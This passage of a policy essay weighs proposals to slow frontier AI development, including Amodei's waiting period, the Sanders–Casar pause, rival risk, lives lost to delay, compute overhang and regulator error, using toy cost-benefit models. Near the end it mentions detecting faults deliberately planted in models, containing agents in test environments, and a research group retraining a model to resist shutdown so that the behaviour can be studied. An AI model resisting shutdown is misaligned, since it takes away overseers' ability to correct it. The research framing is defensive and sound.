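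His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), appeared on 30 November and turned these ideas into five principles for legislation, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*. Frontier companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block a model's training or release. Evaluators would work inside every company, and a company couldn't train or deploy models above certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety.

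The remaining principle is what Amodei calls a speed limit. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares the limit to a "control rod" in a nuclear reactor.

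Anthropic has adopted a weaker version for itself. It waits 14 days, during which safety and security researchers can use the new model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could get longer. The company has also postponed its next model's main training run from November to January at the earliest, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Parekh reports that more than 100 technical staff are moving to alignment and security work, joining dozens who had already moved.

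Anthropic gives something up by taking these steps, but they are experiments that it can abandon. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Not all of its competitors have slowed down either. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November.

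The proposed wait may also be too short for Amodei's own purpose. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The waits add up over several generations of AI models, but the total effect is small because research continues during each wait with the best model the company has already approved, which is only slightly worse than the new one. If the delay scales in proportion to the 60-day case, gaining one year would require a wait of about six months. The forecast depends on a single model of how AI research speeds up, but its explanation for the small effect is convincing.

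Amodei's other principles could slow companies further. The rule linking capability to safety might stop a training run altogether, but the time gained would depend on limits that nobody has set yet.

Some critics want development to stop, not just slow down. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop the car instead of slowing down. He considers a case in which six more generations of Claude lead to the critical point, so six waits of 14 days would add up to only 84 days. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's essay with a similar demand, again calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*).

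The table compares these plans with the one in annawang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), which suggests delaying almost all internal use.

| Plan | What has to wait | How long | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own rule | Using a new frontier model to improve future ones | 14 days | May use the new model |
| Amodei's proposed law | The same, for significantly more capable models | 60 to 90 days at first; an agency can extend it | Outside the rule, which covers only work on capabilities |
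| annawang's proposal | All internal use of a substantially more capable model, except safety testing | 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90 | Testing may go ahead; other uses wait |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Development of advanced AI | Until federal rules are in place | The sponsors' summaries mention no exemption |

The Sanders–Casar pause would provide much more time than the waiting periods, because a company couldn't keep developing advanced AI with its previous model. But it would also cover more useful work, and it would end when officials finished writing rules, whether or not researchers had solved any safety problem by then.

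### Foreign rivals

The most common objection to any American slowdown is that China would continue. President Trump has used this argument to support lighter regulation, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei also gives it as a reason to reject a full pause, since he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

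A rival can be added to the break-even condition. If the delay gives a less careful developer an additional probability q of taking the lead, and that developer's risk of catastrophe is higher by d, the delay is worthwhile only if

(Δp − q × d) × L > B.

In the original example, Δp is 1 point. If the delay gives the rival a 10 per cent chance of taking the lead, and the risk is 5 points higher with the rival ahead, the net fall in risk is 0.5 points. That is worth $5 trillion, more than the $3 trillion cost. At 20 per cent, the delay doesn't lower the risk at all. Someone who fears an authoritarian superpower for other reasons would add that loss separately.

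Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A delay of 126 days would use up about 35 to 70 per cent of that lead. A delay of a year or two would use up all of it unless Chinese companies also slowed down.

InfoCom reports that Amodei wants to slow Chinese rivals by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, ending remote access from China to data centres, and protecting model weights and secret methods from theft. He also wants stricter measures to stop rivals from distilling American models, though they would have less to copy if American developers slowed down. These measures could make a delay of several months fairly safe. A long pause would be riskier, because some chips get past export controls and a determined government can eventually build its own.

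An agreement with China would address the problem more directly, but each side would have to check what the other was doing in its data centres. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that America's lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that he should say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. If he would not, his real reason for opposing a pause is the loss of benefits or his confidence in safe development, and a treaty would not change his mind.

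### Medicines that arrive late

A delay could cause deaths as well as financial losses. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a third of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 20 million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would cause 8 billion, so the delay would have to lower the risk of one by more than 0.25 percentage points to prevent more deaths than it caused. Even if AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be only 0.75 points.

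The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most developed version of this objection in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only the interests of people now alive and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. Import AI (2026) quotes his reply to writers who say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence: "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off people makes the best date for building superintelligence even earlier.

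But someone could agree with Bostrom that a 20 per cent risk is better than never building superintelligence, and still wait a year if that would cut the risk to 18 per cent. In his own models, a short delay near the end is often best. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes his summary, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Amodei's waiting period is closer to this than a long early pause would be.

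Bostrom also says in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he left out the view that mainly seeks to reduce the risk to humanity's future. This omission matters because, if future generations count and number nine times the present population, the risk reduction needed to offset the 20 million lives drops from 0.25 percentage points to 0.025.

The number of lives lost to a slowdown also depends on what the law stops. During a pause on new models, medical researchers could keep using existing ones, and a narrow program that designs drugs might not be affected. The researchers would lose only the improvement that a newer general model would have brought that year. Far more lives would be lost if the law broadly deterred hospitals and drug companies, leading them to give up lawful AI projects.

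### Ending a pause

Another objection is that governments rarely end emergency measures on time. People may blame an official who lets a dangerous project resume if it causes a disaster, but few will blame one for extending a pause that keeps a medicine from being invented. The US pause on funding for risky virus research, for example, lasted more than three years while officials wrote new rules.

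In the earlier example, a two-year delay gains $15 trillion in reduced risk and costs $6 trillion, leaving society $9 trillion better off. If the pause lasted ten years and the risk stopped falling after the third, it would gain $17 trillion and cost $30 trillion, leaving society $13 trillion worse off. Supporters of the pause can reply that a company can also make its delay too short, and that this mistake may be irreversible. That is a good reason to allow an extension if there is new evidence of danger, but not to make the pause indefinite from the start.

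Ending a pause is also dangerous, because companies would keep buying chips and improving their methods while they waited, and their first model afterwards could be much more capable than their last one before. Researchers call this an overhang. If the computing power used in the largest training runs normally grows four- or fivefold a year, a company could make a year's increase in a single step, without studying the models it would otherwise have built in between. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also takes into account that a laboratory that waits has more computing power when it resumes.

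This is why annawang would let training continue during the wait and restrict only the use of the resulting model. She worries that a rule blocking further training would also lead developers to submit fewer intermediate versions for testing. Amodei's waiting period has the same advantage. The Sanders–Casar pause would stop development and so carries a greater risk of a jump, although some companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them.

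A staged restart would reduce the problem. If each new training run could use at most twice the computing power of the last, a company would need three runs to reach four and a half times its starting level, and evaluators could examine each model before the next run began. Companies would find this frustrating, and a regulator would need to verify how much computing power they used.

### Mistakes by regulators

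Whoever decides which models are dangerous may be wrong or too close to the industry. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan, according to Freedom Bunker. He objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also warns of regulatory capture, but that argument is weaker here because Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

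Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project worry that regulators will be too lenient. According to Common Dreams, they argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so a regulator who judges each model separately may simply approve whatever companies submit. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says that the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted would limit the government's power to block dangerous models, and that this doesn't match Amodei's essays. He predicts that Anthropic will oppose strong legislation in practice. Its response to bills in the new Congress will test that prediction.

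A fixed waiting period leaves less room for both mistakes. An official doesn't need to predict a model's behaviour to count 60 days, and a company can't shorten the wait by writing a persuasive report. Officials would still have to decide which models were "significantly" more capable than earlier ones. annawang would penalise a developer that wrongly claimed its model was exempt. It would also require developers to give an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact model, to show when the waiting period began.

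Amodei would also keep ordinary liability, so a company that satisfied the regulator could still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness. This helps if officials misjudge a moderate risk, but not if they misjudge a catastrophic one.

### Why a general chill is a poor substitute

A supporter of a slowdown might welcome a vague law with severe penalties because, even if its definitions are bad, it may slow development by making developers and their lawyers more cautious. But it may deter researchers who study the danger more than it deters the companies that create it, because researchers gain less from each project and are more afraid of prison.

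A toy calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose AI will reach a dangerous level of capability in two years. Safety researchers do 10 units of work a year, and the probability of catastrophe is

p = 20% × 0.5^(W/20),

where W is the amount of safety work they finish in time. Every 20 units halve the risk. As before, a catastrophe costs $1,000 trillion and each year of delay costs $3 trillion.

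| Rule | Safety work finished | Risk of catastrophe | Net gain over no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 20 units | 10% | — |
| Delays frontier capability work by a year | 30 units | 7.1% | $26 trillion |
| Same delay, with safety research halved during the extra year | 25 units | 8.4% | $13 trillion |
| Same delay, with safety research halved throughout | 15 units | 11.9% | −$22 trillion |
| No delay, with safety research halved throughout | 10 units | 14.1% | −$41 trillion |

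The rule that delays frontier work and halves safety research throughout leaves the world in more danger than no rule at all. Researchers have three years instead of two, but they work at half the pace. In general, if T is the time available without a rule, D the delay, and f the share of safety research that continues, the rule lowers the risk only if

f × (T + D) > T.

A one-year delay lowers the risk only if at least two-thirds of safety research continues. If the law halves that research, the delay must exceed two years to lower the risk at all. The last row shows what might happen if large companies ignored a vague law while universities obeyed it.

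The figures are invented, and cutting some safety research would do less harm than the formula implies, because that work is less useful than assumed or helps developers build more capable systems. A law might also discourage research in universities while companies expand theirs, as Anthropic says it is doing. Even so, a legislator who wants to give safety research more time has a strong reason to protect that research.

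Anthropic's exception matters because safety researchers also need access to capable models. Without it, a waiting period would delay the people testing a new model as well as those using it to build the next one. If a company passed off ordinary capability research as safety work, evaluators inside the company would be more likely to notice than a prosecutor investigating a year later.

### Keeping a slowdown temporary

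The simplest protection is an end date. A law could make a pause lapse after 12 months unless Congress voted to renew it, so its supporters would have to make the case for it again. But a company might do nothing about safety and wait for the law to expire. A shorter pause with a limited number of extensions would reduce that temptation and still set a final end date.

The law should also state conditions for resuming. Researchers might have to show that their methods detected faults that other researchers had deliberately planted in models. Evaluators might also have to confirm that a company could keep its agents inside a test environment and protect its model weights from theft. A company that met these conditions early could restart before the end date. Anthropic's training delay has a date but a vaguer condition, since the delay will continue past January if the company isn't satisfied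 with its progress. Under the Sanders–Casar pause, a developer couldn't know in advance what it must do to resume or when it could do so.

Narrow coverage matters as much as either of these, because it limits what society loses if the pause lasts too long. annawang would apply the wait only to a model substantially more capable than the last model that completed it, and would exempt small models by setting a fixed minimum level of capability. An auditor could also end the wait early for a single model in an emergency, for example to counter another system that was already causing damage. Under this rule, the university group could retrain its small model to resist shutdown, and learn how to detect that behaviour, while the largest developers waited.
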